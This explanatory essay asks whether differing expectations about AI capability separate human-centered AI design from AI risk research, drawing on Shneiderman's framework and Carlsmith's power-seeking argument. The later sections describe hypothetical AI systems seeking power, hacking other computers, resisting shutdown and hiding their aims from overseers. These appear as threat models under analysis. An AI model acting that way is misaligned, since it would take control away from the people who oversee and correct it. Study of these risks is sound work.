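# Do different expectations about AI capabilities divide human-centered AI from AI risk research?

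## The two fields and the claim that expectations divide them

Human-centered AI and AI risk research both study how artificial intelligence affects people and how to keep those effects good. Human-centered AI (HCAI) is a design and research movement that builds AI to extend people's abilities while keeping it under their control. AI risk research studies how advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, including through humans losing control of it, and how to prevent that. Hardly anyone in either field wants AI to escape human control, yet the two fields have very different priorities. One explanation is that they expect different kinds of AI. HCAI researchers picture a tool used for a known task, while risk researchers picture a system that can do nearly anything and acts on its own. This explanation is attractive because it would mean that evidence could settle the disagreement about priorities.

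HCAI grew out of human-computer interaction, which has studied how to fit computers to the people who use them since the personal-computer boom of the 1980s. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, the opening chapter of a handbook, describes HCAI as a design philosophy, with accompanying methods, that aims to strengthen people's abilities rather than replace people. *AI Assistance for UX* (2024), a literature review, lists HCAI's main lines of research as making AI better at augmenting people, finding design methods for safe and trustworthy systems, and protecting individuals and societies from AI's effects. The field mostly produces guidance for people who build products, such as design frameworks and interface guidelines. Its best-known figure is probably the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman. In his book *Human-Centered AI*, which Andrada reviews in *On Human-Centered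 Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that high automation and high human control are compatible, and recommends "supertools", very powerful systems that still serve as a person's instrument. Xu dates Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI to 2018.

AI risk research began as speculation. *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) traces the field's central worry to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 of thinking machines taking control, and its modern form to writers such as Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell. Part of the field still works on arguments, such as the argument that a capable system pursuing almost any goal would gain from acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. Much of the rest is now testing and engineering. The organisation METR, for example, assesses whether the newest models could pose catastrophic risks.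 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists loss-of-control risk under its own heading within risk assessment, and also covers more ordinary work on specifying, building and verifying systems. The nations at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, UK, mandated the field's broadest joint product, a series of reports. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026).

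### Four properties that come apart

Expectations about "AI" can concern several different things, and researchers do not agree on the vocabulary. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) notes the lack of consensus on "agency" and "autonomy", then uses the words almost interchangeably. It is useful to distinguish them here, as Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) do in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*.

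*Capability* is how well a system performs, which in practice usually means its scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). *Generality* is the range of tasks on which its performance reaches a chosen threshold. *Agency* is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, though for software "intention" can mean just an impetus for action. *Autonomy* is the extent to which a system is designed to work without its user's involvement.

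Feng and colleagues illustrate the difference between agency and autonomy with an example. A program that can only use a calculator has little agency because there is not much it can do, but it is highly autonomous if it runs all day in the background and nobody checks its results. A program that can browse the web, write files and run code, but stops to ask its user for feedback, has more agency and less autonomy.

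Capability and generality can also vary independently. A chess engine beats every human player but can do nothing else, so it is superhuman only in the narrow sense of being better than the best humans at one task. A generally superhuman AI would be better than them at nearly all cognitive tasks, and leaving out the word "generally" causes a good deal of confusion. A plain chatbot, by contrast, can translate, give advice and write code, but not necessarily at an expert's level, and it takes few actions beyond returning text.

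Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, graded four real systems from 0 to 5 on four components of agency: autonomy, generality, efficacy and goal complexity. Efficacy is how much a system can change its surroundings and how consequential those surroundings are. Goal complexity is how far a system can break a goal into parts and manage them together.

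| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The car is the most autonomous of the four systems but less general than either language model. AlphaGo plays Go at a superhuman level, but its row doesn't show this, so capability needs its own measure. The grades are Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's judgements, not measurements, and newer models have long surpassed the two language models in the table. Neither point matters much here, because the table is only used to show that the properties can vary separately.

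Autonomy and capability do tend to go together, though. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that new tools can sharply change a model's profile without any change to the model itself, so the step from general chatbot to general *agent* (a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little direction) can be short. Measurement blurs the distinction further because, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. Feng and colleagues object that developers choose how autonomous an agent is. They imagine an agent helping with economic research, keep its model, tools and request fixed, and vary only the user's role. At the lowest level, the user plans the research and asks the agent for summaries. Two levels up, the agent plans and does the work, and consults the user about direction.

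The *capability trajectory*, meaning how far, how fast and how generally AI abilities grow, does not determine how much autonomy people will give AI systems. A designer and a risk researcher can therefore have identical capability forecasts and still disagree. The designer may expect highly capable systems and plan to keep the user in charge of each one. The researcher may accept that this design is possible but doubt that companies would stick to it, or that a sufficiently capable system would stay under the user's control.

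### What would make a forecast a crux

The claim is stronger than the observation that the fields expect different things. It makes the difference in expectations a *crux*, a term that CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, spread through its workshops on reasoning. A belief is a crux between two parties (CFAR's own term is "double crux") if it meets two conditions:

- the parties differ on it;
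- changing it would change the conclusion each of them draws.

LessWrong's *Double Crux* gives the example of two people who disagree about whether a lake is safe for swimming because one believes it has crocodiles and the other believes it has none. Each would switch sides if they changed their mind about the crocodiles, so the crux is whether the lake has crocodiles.

The second condition is harder to meet. Two researchers can argue for years about how fast AI will improve even when neither would change their research plans if the other were right. CFAR also allows for disputes with no single crux, where each person has something like eight supporting beliefs and any five would be enough to support their view. An HCAI researcher might well be in that position. She may doubt that superhuman AI is near, distrust long chains of theoretical reasoning, and think that users have problems today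 that nobody else is fixing. If she changed her mind only about the first, she might still choose the same research.

Applying the idea to fields also stretches it somewhat. CFAR devised the technique for two people in conversation, but a field has no single forecast because its members' forecasts vary, often widely.

### The argument in four premises

With those terms in place, the claim can take the form of an argument.

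1. HCAI's methods presuppose bounded tools (systems with a limited purpose that act only within limits their users set) and known contexts of use (the users, tasks and surroundings for which designers build and test).
2. AI risk research presupposes systems that are general, agentic and possibly superhuman.
3. These presuppositions are forecasts.
4. If members of the two fields shared the forecasts, most of their disagreement about priorities would go.

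Therefore the distance between the fields comes mainly from different expectations about what AI will be able to do.

Premises 1 to 3 together supply the first condition for a crux, which is that the parties make different predictions. Premise 4 supplies the second condition. Different kinds of evidence are relevant to the two conditions.

The premise that **HCAI presupposes bounded tools** probably fits Shneiderman's part of the field better than the whole, and human control may be the more widely shared assumption. Xu contrasts older automation, such as washing machines and elevators, with AI systems whose behavior can shift and which may initiate actions themselves. He describes the newer systems as both tools and possible collaborators, but insists that people keep ultimate authority. In *On some foundational aspects of human centered Artificial Intelligence*, Serafini, Barbosa and colleagues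 (2021) found no clear definition of HCAI and proposed building one around the "HCAI agent", a computational agent with AI components that interacts or collaborates with humans. Other evidence comes from how HCAI methods work and what happened to them once people began using chatbots for jobs that no designer had listed.

The claim that AI risk research presupposes general, agentic and possibly superhuman systems describes research on loss of control fairly well but overstates what the rest of the field assumes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does presuppose generality, since it covers only the most capable general-purpose systems, but not all the risks it covers require agency or superhuman ability. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* summarises the safety report's categories as malicious use, malfunctions (unreliability as well as loss of control)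 and systemic risks such as effects on labor markets. A criminal who uses a model to write fraudulent messages needs neither an agent nor a superhuman machine, and the safety report counts some of its risks as already causing documented harm.

The claim that expectations divide the two fields treats their presuppositions as forecasts. A working assumption can be a prediction, but it can also be a norm, a description of present technology, or a decision about what to study. Close reading is the main way to tell which, and a single passage may contain more than one. In one entry of a list of AI's limitations, for example, Xu predicts that for the foreseeable future AI alone will fail at many complex or unfamiliar situations, and adds that humans must keep the final decision. New evidence could refute the prediction, but not the norm, at least not in the same way. Elsewhere in the chapter, Xu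 expects AI systems to keep gaining abilities they now lack, so he is not predicting that progress will stop.

Premise 3 is hard to apply to AI risk research because preparing for something differs from predicting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* starts from the uncertainty governments face: they may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Someone who sees a 10% chance of generally superhuman AI within twenty years can think it reasonable to work on the problem now. The premise therefore has to cover both the probabilities people assign and a judgment separate from any forecast, namely how high a probability must be before it should change anyone's priorities.

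**Shared forecasts would remove most of the disagreement.** This premise is a counterfactual and the hardest of the four to test. Jha and colleagues argue briefly for something close to it. They reason that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who put other aims first must think a takeover implausible, which is a disagreement about facts. They give a good example of how a forecast can divide researchers. A researcher worried about misinformation will welcome a model that invents fewer falsehoods, but one worried about takeover may object unless the improvement comes with specific countermeasures. The improvement also makes the model more competent, and a competent model with hidden aims is harder to oversee. A researcher who didn't expect hidden aims would have no such objection. But the general argument overlooks other reasons for setting different priorities. Someone can think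 a takeover quite possible and still doubt that any research done today would help, and Jha and colleagues themselves acknowledge that the camps differ over how much speculation is acceptable in good research.

It also matters which forecasts the parties would share. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into camps, two of which largely agree that AI will soon far exceed human ability. One of these camps expects the first developer to dominate the world, while the other expects humanity to lose control of the technology and perhaps die out. They disagree about whether the operators of such a system could keep it under control. People can therefore agree on how capable AI will become and still fear different outcomes. If "forecasts" in premise 4 includes forecasts about whether AI can be controlled, the premise becomes more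 plausible, but the conclusion becomes less about capabilities.

The most direct evidence on premise 4 comes from studies that ask people what would change their minds. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people with sharply opposed estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover). The participants looked for questions that could be resolved by 2030 and whose answers could change their minds. The best question they found would close only about 5% of the gap between their estimates.

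### Whose disagreement the evidence describes

That study's evidence about skeptics could easily be mistaken for evidence about HCAI researchers. Its eleven skeptics were nine "superforecasters", generalists with strong forecasting records, and two domain experts, none of them recruited as HCAI researchers. Public skeptics are also a varied group. Jha and colleagues quote both Yann LeCun, who has spent his career building AI systems, and the linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of such systems, dismissing fears of takeover, but the two probably have different reasons.

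AI ethics researchers, who study harms such as bias and unfair treatment, are another group. Jha and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Roytburg and Miller, who found that papers in AI ethics and papers in AI safety mostly cite their own side. The analysis compared ethics with safety, so it doesn't measure the gap between HCAI and risk research, though people sometimes read it that way. HCAI and AI ethics do overlap. *What is Human-Centeredness in Human-Centered AI?* (2025) credits the AI Now Institute, the Partnership on AI and Stanford's institute with extending HCAI research toward inclusive and accountable practice. But the overlap is too small for one group to stand in for the other. An HCAI designer who tests hospital software may never have stated a view on superhuman AI, and her expectations can't be inferred from a survey of skeptics or a map of ethics citations.

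## What human-centered AI assumes about tools and their use

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, draws human control and computer automation as separate axes of a diagram, so a system can be high on both, and he makes that combination the usual target for designers. He rejects engineers' long-held assumption that the more a machine does by itself, the less its user controls. Sheridan and Verplank's widely cited 1978 scale reflects that assumption. Its ten levels run from a computer that gives no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. Much of HCAI builds on Shneiderman's diagram, so it is a good first test of the premise that the field assumes bounded tools and known contexts of use.

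### Control and automation on separate axes

An elevator is one of Shneiderman's plainest examples of a machine in the target corner. Passengers press a button, see it light up, and watch the floor display. The automation opens the doors only at a floor, coordinates several cars and keeps them from falling even if a cable breaks, and firefighters can override it. Similarly, a phone camera sets the focus and exposure and compensates for shaking hands, while the user sees the picture in advance and can touch the screen to focus on something else. "Human control" here means choosing the goal, seeing what the machine is doing and being able to correct it, without having to do the work or direct its details.

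He also shows how one product could sit in any corner of the diagram. A morphine drip that delivers a fixed dose has little automation and gives the patient little control. Using sensors to choose the dose adds automation without giving the patient more control. Letting the patient squeeze a trigger for more morphine does give them more control, and a lockout of 6 to 10 minutes between doses guards against overdose. He recommends combining the trigger with sensors and machine learning that fit the dose to the patient, and adding a hospital control center that monitors hundreds of pumps.

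The target corner isn't right for everything. Airbags and pacemakers have to act before anyone could approve the action, and people who play the piano want to do it themselves. Shneiderman also warns against both excessive human control and excessive automation. Aircraft have interlocks that stop pilots from engaging reverse thrust in the air, because full human control there would be deadly. The designers of the Boeing 737 MAX believed that an automated flight-control system could not fail, so they left it out of the manual and nobody trained the pilots to override it.

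This gives the premise only partial support. Shneiderman doesn't assume that designers know the context of use. He thinks that complex, poorly understood tasks in varying contexts need both high human control and high automation. He would let the computer take over more only when the context is standardized, as it is in an elevator shaft. But the thermostats, dishwashers, cameras and pain pumps in his examples each have one narrow purpose. One of his interface rules also suggests tools with a narrow purpose. It calls for a continuous display of the objects and actions of interest, so a designer has to know roughly what those are in advance.

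Shneiderman acknowledges that the field still needs objective measures of control. Without them, it's unclear whether someone who tells a program to organise a conference has the same kind of control as an elevator passenger, though both give one instruction and wait. He also mentions that people find it hard to stay vigilant when they rarely have to act, so a person can be formally in charge of a system without really supervising it.

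### Four metaphors for designers

Shneiderman later added four metaphors to give designers more concrete goals. Xu describes these metaphors and the popular images of AI they compete with.

| Metaphor | Competing image | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| Supertool | Intelligent agent | Directs a powerful tool through rich displays and reversible actions |
| Tele-bot | Teammate | Operates a remote device with continuous feedback |
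| Control center | System with "assured autonomy" | Supervises automated systems and steps in when necessary |
| Active appliance | Humanoid robot | Chooses the settings and lets the machine do a well-defined task |

Only the active appliance has an explicitly limited task. Xu describes it as autonomous within clear, well-understood boundaries, like a washing machine. The definition of a supertool doesn't limit its purpose, and it counts as a tool because a person controls it. Xu also thinks the metaphors leave room for social robots and AI teammates, provided that humans keep final authority. Shneiderman, however, says that computers are not teammates or collaborators.

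The emphasis on who is in charge helps explain why people can apply the framework to chatbots. *Rethinking Generative AI Literacy* (2026) uses the two axes for generative AI in schools, with teachers keeping control over consequential decisions and free to refuse the technology. A chatbot that can draft a lesson, mark an essay and write a poem has no single purpose, yet the axes still make sense for it. Human control therefore looks more basic to the framework than the assumption that a tool has a single purpose, which may have come mostly from the machines Shneiderman chose as examples.

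### Context of use in a clinic

HCAI's working methods depend on knowing how a system will be used, much more than the diagram does. They come from human-centered design, whose international standard, ISO 9241-210, defines the context of use as the users, goals and tasks, resources, and environment. In the standard's design cycle, a team studies the context of use, specifies what users require, produces a design and evaluates it against those requirements. The team then returns to whichever step the evaluation showed to be inadequate.

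Xu's own HCAI process joins this cycle to the life cycle of an AI system, from data collection to monitoring after release. He also quotes Desolda and colleagues' definition of HCAI systems, which refers to "specified" users, tasks and goals.

Suppose a clinic wants an assistant that books appointments by text message. The table shows the cycle for this assistant and marks where the team needs to know about users, tasks or failure modes (the ways the assistant can go wrong).

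| Step | What the team does | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Study the context of use | Watches receptionists take calls, interviews patients, and lists the tasks: book, move, cancel | Users, tasks |
| Specify requirements | Decides that most patients should be able to book within two minutes, that two patients must never get the same slot, and that anyone who mentions chest pain must reach a nurse | Users, tasks, failure modes |
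| Produce a design | Builds a prototype that offers free slots, asks for confirmation and lets patients undo a booking | Users, tasks, failure modes |
| Evaluate the design | Asks patients to carry out the listed tasks, then counts successful bookings and each kind of error | Users, tasks, failure modes |

The requirement about chest pain shows why failure modes matter so early, because nobody would write it without first imagining a patient who texts about chest pain. Evaluation probably depends most on prior knowledge. From a test with twenty patients, the team can learn about the clinic's other patients only if the twenty resemble them and the test tasks resemble what people will ask for.

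The team doesn't need to know all this on the first day. Designers expect to be wrong, so they test repeatedly to find out what they missed. Suppose that after release patients start asking whether to skip their blood-pressure pills before a blood test. If the team is monitoring the assistant, it will notice and can then block such questions or treat them as a new task, with its own requirements and tests. So the method assumes that the uses are few enough to list and change slowly enough for the team to keep up, which is a weaker assumption than complete foreknowledge.

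This can fail even for a system with one narrow purpose. Google Flu Trends tried to predict flu outbreaks from what people searched for. Shneiderman recounts that it worked at first, but search algorithms and users' habits then changed in ways the programmers hadn't anticipated, and Google withdrew it.

### Telling users what a system can do

Designers need similar knowledge to follow guidelines for AI interfaces. In 2019, Amershi and colleagues published Microsoft's 18 guidelines for human-AI interaction, which range from a user's first encounter with a system to changes over time. The first two are to make clear what the system can do and how well it can do it.

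Under the first guideline, the clinic's assistant might open by telling patients that it can book, move and cancel appointments. Under the second, it might warn them that it sometimes confuses doctors with the same surname, so they should check the name. The team needs only a list of abilities to write the first message, but for the second it needs to know what kinds of errors the assistant makes and how often. An error rate holds only for a particular mix of requests. If the assistant handles 98 of 100 test requests correctly and the clinic then takes on many patients who write in Turkish, the team has to measure the error rate again.

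Designers can follow the first guideline without knowing everything a system can do. The clinic could use a model that can also discuss symptoms, block it from doing so, and announce only the three booking tasks. The message would then describe what the assistant is allowed to do, and would stay true as long as the block held. Designers probably like such limits partly because they can set them without knowing all of a system's abilities, but they still need to know how well it does the permitted tasks.

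Designers had noticed the problem of unknown AI abilities well before chatbots became popular. In *Re-examining Whether, Why, and How Human-AI Interaction Is Uniquely Difficult to Design* (2020), Yang, Steinfeld and colleagues traced the special difficulty of AI design to uncertainty about what AI can do and to the complexity of its outputs, which range from simple to complex and adaptive. They distinguished four levels of AI systems and found that designers face a different subset of the design difficulties at each level.

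Later work describes the same difficulties from the practitioner's side. *Unpacking Human-AI interactions* (2024) notes that designers often have a broad idea of what machine learning offers but lack specifics. *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice* (2022) adds that AI systems may change as they learn from feedback and may give different results for the same input, which makes it hard to present them in a way that fits users' expectations.

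HCAI's methods assume that capabilities are known, but this does not show that HCAI researchers predict capabilities will stay known. These researchers describe unknown capabilities as an obstacle to good design, as one would expect from people whose methods work best when capabilities are known.

### Two senses of "bounded"

"Bounded" can mean that a system has limited abilities, or that people limit what it is for and what it does on its own. HCAI researchers generally don't object to highly capable systems. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, a web page introducing his book, Shneiderman (2022) promises that HCAI technologies "bring superhuman capabilities". He wants to limit independent action, and his examples usually have a limited purpose too. Great ability is compatible with these limits because, as Feng and colleagues argue, developers can choose how autonomous a system is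 separately from how capable it is.

The superhuman capabilities in Shneiderman's phrase seem to belong to the person using the tool, much as someone with a telescope sees farther than anyone without one. A chess engine is itself superhuman, since it beats human players no matter who moves its pieces. HCAI can also accommodate chess engines, because they have a narrow purpose and their users decide when to run them.

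A system that was better than people at nearly everything would be harder to control in Shneiderman's sense, even if it did nothing without permission, because his kind of control requires users to recognise mistakes. The camera's owner can see that it has focused on a bush instead of the person behind it, and a receptionist can see that the assistant has booked the wrong doctor. If the assistant scheduled every operation in a large hospital, and did it better than any human planner could, the receptionist could still stop it, but she would find it much harder to tell whether she should.

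HCAI therefore depends on a modest expectation about capability, namely that people will be able to judge what their tools produce. Better displays and explanations may extend the range of work people can judge. How far they can extend it is an empirical question that can't be settled with a diagram showing high control alongside high automation.

The range of a tool's purposes and how independently it acts also vary separately. A spreadsheet has countless uses that its designers never listed, but this rarely causes alarm because it only carries out the calculations a user sets up. A pacemaker acts without the user's approval but has a single purpose. HCAI researchers can accept both. A system that had an open-ended purpose and also acted independently would strain their methods, because neither the designer's list of tasks nor the user's supervision would limit it. Research on loss of control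 also centers on such systems.

HCAI's methods assume that a team can list a system's uses and that people can judge its results, but they don't assume that AI is weak. Shneiderman's framework, the best known in HCAI, assumes less than the methods do, since he offers human control partly as a way to cope with contexts that designers don't understand.

### Shneiderman's claim about what machines can do

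One passage seems to contradict the view that HCAI places no limit on capability. In *Human-Centered AI*, a 2021 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Shneiderman urges readers not to believe that machines working on their own could surpass or replace "any meaningful notion of human intelligence, creativity, and responsibility." This is partly a forecast that generally superhuman AI won't arrive, but the claims about intelligence, creativity, and responsibility need separate treatment.

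His claim about intelligence and creativity concerns what machines will be able to do, and it is bold because he puts no time limit on it. He argues that machine learning fails in novel situations because it lacks common sense and higher cognition, and that it repeats the past, including past mistakes. He also finds efforts to give machines causal understanding shallow compared with what people do. Progress in AI could undermine all of these reasons. Elsewhere in the essay he makes a milder and more explicit prediction, that future technologies are "more likely" to be supertools and active appliances than teammates or partners.

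But the word "meaningful" makes the bold claim hard to test. If a machine outperformed people on some measure of intelligence, a defender could always reply that the measure missed what is meaningful about intelligence.

Responsibility is a normative question, because no test score could show that a machine ought to be held responsible for a patient's death. Shneiderman says people must be able to anticipate what automation will do because they, not the machines, are responsible for it. His position on weapons is also normative. He grants that the case for autonomy in defensive systems can be strong but still holds that no weapons system should be fully autonomous.

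Part of his view would change if he gave up the forecast. His case against putting autonomy first in design relies partly on a list of failures, including stock-market flash crashes, fatal accidents with self-driving cars and the two 737 MAX crashes. Much more reliable machines would weaken that part of the case.

But other parts don't depend on machines failing. He objects to a home robot that clears an older person's dinner table because it would erode her agency, and a better robot would not remove that objection. He would prefer a small dishwasher built into or beside the table, so she could load the plates herself. He was already arguing for user control in early 1997, in public debates with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, who wanted software agents that take the initiative because they know their users' interests. His position was much the same in 2021, after 24 years of progress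 in computing. A long-held value seems the likelier explanation for this consistency, though he could also have stubbornly kept to a forecast about what machines can do.

### How far expectations vary within the field

The field does not generally share Shneiderman's doubts about machine intelligence. Xu's 2026 handbook chapter is more mixed. He reports an argument that machines will never fully replicate higher human cognition, which is close to Shneiderman's bold claim. But he also takes current systems seriously. He opens with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 as examples, and the handbook devotes five chapters to large language models.

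In the chapter, Xu writes considerably more about agents than about general intelligence. He wants designers to look beyond single systems to "ecosystems" in which many agents, people and organisations interact. At each level, he broadly recommends that people lead, monitor the systems and be able to override them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI, usually meaning AI that can do most cognitive tasks about as well as people) appears in the title of another chapter of the handbook, on testing obedience and control.

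Xu also takes AI's dangers seriously. He compares AI to nuclear and biochemical technology, whose misuse could be disastrous for humanity, and thinks it is harder to regulate because so many people can develop it. *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025) lists the possibility that humans may lose ultimate control of autonomous systems, and proposes design paradigms for autonomous technology and ways of sharing control that preserve human authority. So the worry that drives much of AI risk research is present in HCAI too. Xu expects good design to deal with it, whereas a risk researcher would ask whether humans could still override a system that had reason to evade their control.

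Meredith Ringel Morris, who directs research on human-AI interaction at Google DeepMind, has much higher expectations of AI capabilities. Her talk at a human-computer interaction conference in 2023 was called *AGI is Coming... Is HCI Ready?* That year she was also first author of *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, which proposes a framework for comparing systems by performance, generality and autonomy. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind and has long warned about the risks of advanced AI, was a co-author.

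In *HCI for AGI*, Morris (2025) sets out what the field of human-computer interaction (HCI) should work on as AGI approaches, including new interaction techniques, physical devices, design methods, benchmarks and ways of collecting data. She wants this work to make AI useful and usable, and to help people understand how to reduce its harms. An abstract for one of her talks, published by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes HCI as fundamental to a beneficial path to AGI.

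Morris seems to share the expectation that supposedly separates the fields, yet her priorities are still recognisably those of HCI. The abstract of a January 2026 talk, published by DUB (2026), a design and HCI group at the University of Washington, even mentions helping "progress toward and adoption of advanced AI". Someone who feared losing control of such systems might well object to helping bring them about. Morris works for a company that is trying to build AGI, so she may not be typical. Still, her case shows that a researcher can extend HCI's methods to much more general systems without abandoning the field's aims.

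Jakob Nielsen, one of the best-known usability specialists, makes the boldest forecast. In *UX Roundup*, he expects superintelligence around 2030 and describes it as AI that can do anything better than the most talented human (Nielsen, 2026). He once thought that people would keep judging and selecting AI's work, but now expects AI to have better judgment than people within a few years. This expectation conflicts with a method that relies on people to evaluate results.

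Even so, Nielsen expects humans to stay in charge. He begins with an analogy to lion tamers, but concedes that it fails because lion tamers are smarter than lions. He then argues that evolution gave animals the drive to dominate, survive and reproduce, while AI is designed, so it has no such desires and will do what people tell it. But a system might try to stay switched on without an evolved desire to survive, if doing so helps it complete a task someone gave it. This possibility worries many risk researchers. Nielsen therefore disagrees with them about AI's motivation, although he shares one of their most dramatic expectations about its capability.

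Nielsen and Morris are prominent, so their forecasts don't show what ordinary designers expect. Nielsen summarises a survey of 217 design practitioners in 43 countries, conducted in February and March 2026, in which 86% said they used AI daily or weekly. Among all respondents, 60% still called it an "assistant" and not a "collaborator". That label describes AI's current role in their work, and those who chose it could expect almost anything of AI in 2030.

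## What AI risk research assumes about future systems

Much of the worry about losing control of AI comes from the argument that a capable system with the wrong goals would have reasons to take power away from people. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) breaks this argument into six premises and gives each a probability. Carlsmith was then working on existential risk at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. The paper is a good test of whether AI risk research presupposes general, agentic and possibly superhuman systems, because it shows where the argument relies on a forecast about capability and how much depends on that forecast.

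### Three properties of a dangerous system

Carlsmith's argument concerns systems with three properties, which he abbreviates to APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware).

- *Advanced capability*: the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- *Agentic planning*: it makes plans and carries them out in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
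- *Strategic awareness*: its model of the world is good enough to show what gaining or keeping power over people would do for its plans.

A strategically aware system could predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off. Carlsmith counts AlphaGo as a planner, but it can't do this because it models only the Go board. A language model that writes a business plan on request isn't a planner in his sense unless it uses plans to choose its own outputs. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which restates Carlsmith's premises as separate claims, lists situational awareness as a related precondition, meaning that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use.

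These properties are less demanding than the premise. Carlsmith doesn't require "AGI" or "superintelligence", and he knows his criteria are loose enough to include some systems that might not threaten anyone. He doesn't require much freedom of action either, since a system that can only answer questions can still be a planner. "Agentic" therefore fits his argument well, but "superhuman" applies only in certain powerful fields. Generality matters mainly because strategic awareness requires broad knowledge of the world.

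### Six premises, one capability forecast

Each probability in Carlsmith's argument assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | Capability |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | Incentives |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Alignment |
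| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Deployment |
| 5. Some of this power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | Society's response |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Values |

Only the first premise is purely a capability forecast. The premise about incentives is partly technical, because Carlsmith uses "incentives" broadly. He says that if people want tables and flammable wood is the cheapest material, there are incentives to make flammable tables. He expects APS systems mostly because planning seems useful for work such as running a company or a series of experiments. But he warns that people have a poor record of guessing which human abilities a machine will need for a task.

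HCAI researchers could reasonably contest this premise. It would be false if Shneiderman's supertools did the valuable work as well as agents do, and Carlsmith says discovering this would be "a substantial source of comfort". But he doubts that dividing the work among specialised tools would be enough. One program could generate business plans, a second could predict their earnings, a third could predict whether a panel of human judges would find the plans legal and ethical, and a fourth could assign the tasks. Together they would form a planning agent, even though none of them would have running the company as its goal. People could do some of these jobs as a check on the rest, but Carlsmith expects pressure to replace them because they would slow the process down.

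*Alignment*, the subject of the third premise, is the problem of making a system pursue the objectives its designers intend. Carlsmith thinks it would be very hard to build a system that never seeks unintended power, but that it might be much easier to build one that behaves well in the situations it meets, so he gives the premise a probability of only 40%. The next two premises depend heavily on whether companies and governments would respond to the warning shots he expects before a trillion-dollar disaster (about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina).

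Multiplying the six numbers gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%. The note gives only the new total, so it doesn't show whether he had changed his mind about capabilities, alignment or something else.

Carlsmith invites readers with other forecasts to substitute their own numbers. Someone certain that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 would get a total of about 8% instead of 5%. Someone who put the probability at 10%, below which Carlsmith would find a forecast "weirdly confident", would get 0.8%. If we keep his 65% forecast and vary only the alignment premise, the total is about 1.3% with that premise at 10% and about 10% with it at 80%. A low enough capability forecast can reduce the estimated risk to almost nothing, but two people who share a forecast can still have risk estimates that differ by a factor of eight.

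Other people in the field thought the estimate was too low. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* said that 5% implies 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen, which the commenter found far too confident. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objected that Carlsmith asks how a catastrophe might come about rather than how humanity might reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. Carlsmith accepts that a long chain of premises can push an estimate down, but points out that judging the conclusion as a whole can hide how many things have to be true at once. He also calls his estimate a lower bound, since AI could seize power even if one of the premises were false. These disagreements don't change which premises are about capability.

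### Why different goals would lead to the same means

Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and has a flaw in its objectives. In certain storms it sends electricity to town A and cuts off town B. This could do serious harm, but people would notice and fix it. The system would be much more dangerous if it also hacked into other computers to improve its planning, or resisted attempts to take it off the grid. *Instrumental convergence* is the hypothesis that agents with very different goals will tend to behave in these ways, because the same few means are useful for almost any goal.

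An agent with more money, computing power or influence has more options, which makes it more likely to be able to reach an outcome it prefers. An agent that is switched off has no options, or as Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An agent doesn't have to value power or survival for its own sake to pursue them, as long as its model of the world is good enough for it to recognize that they are useful.

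Bostrom, following Stephen Omohundro, listed five things that most agents would have reason to pursue: staying in existence, keeping their current goals, becoming smarter, developing technology and acquiring resources. Carlsmith sees a rudimentary example in an OpenAI experiment with two teams of AI players in a simulated game of hide-and-seek. The developers rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them. Neither team got any reward for touching the blocks and ramps in the game, yet both learned to take control of them. The hiders even learned to lock away ramps they had no use for, so that the seekers couldn't use them. Carlsmith doesn't claim that the players were planning in any rich sense.

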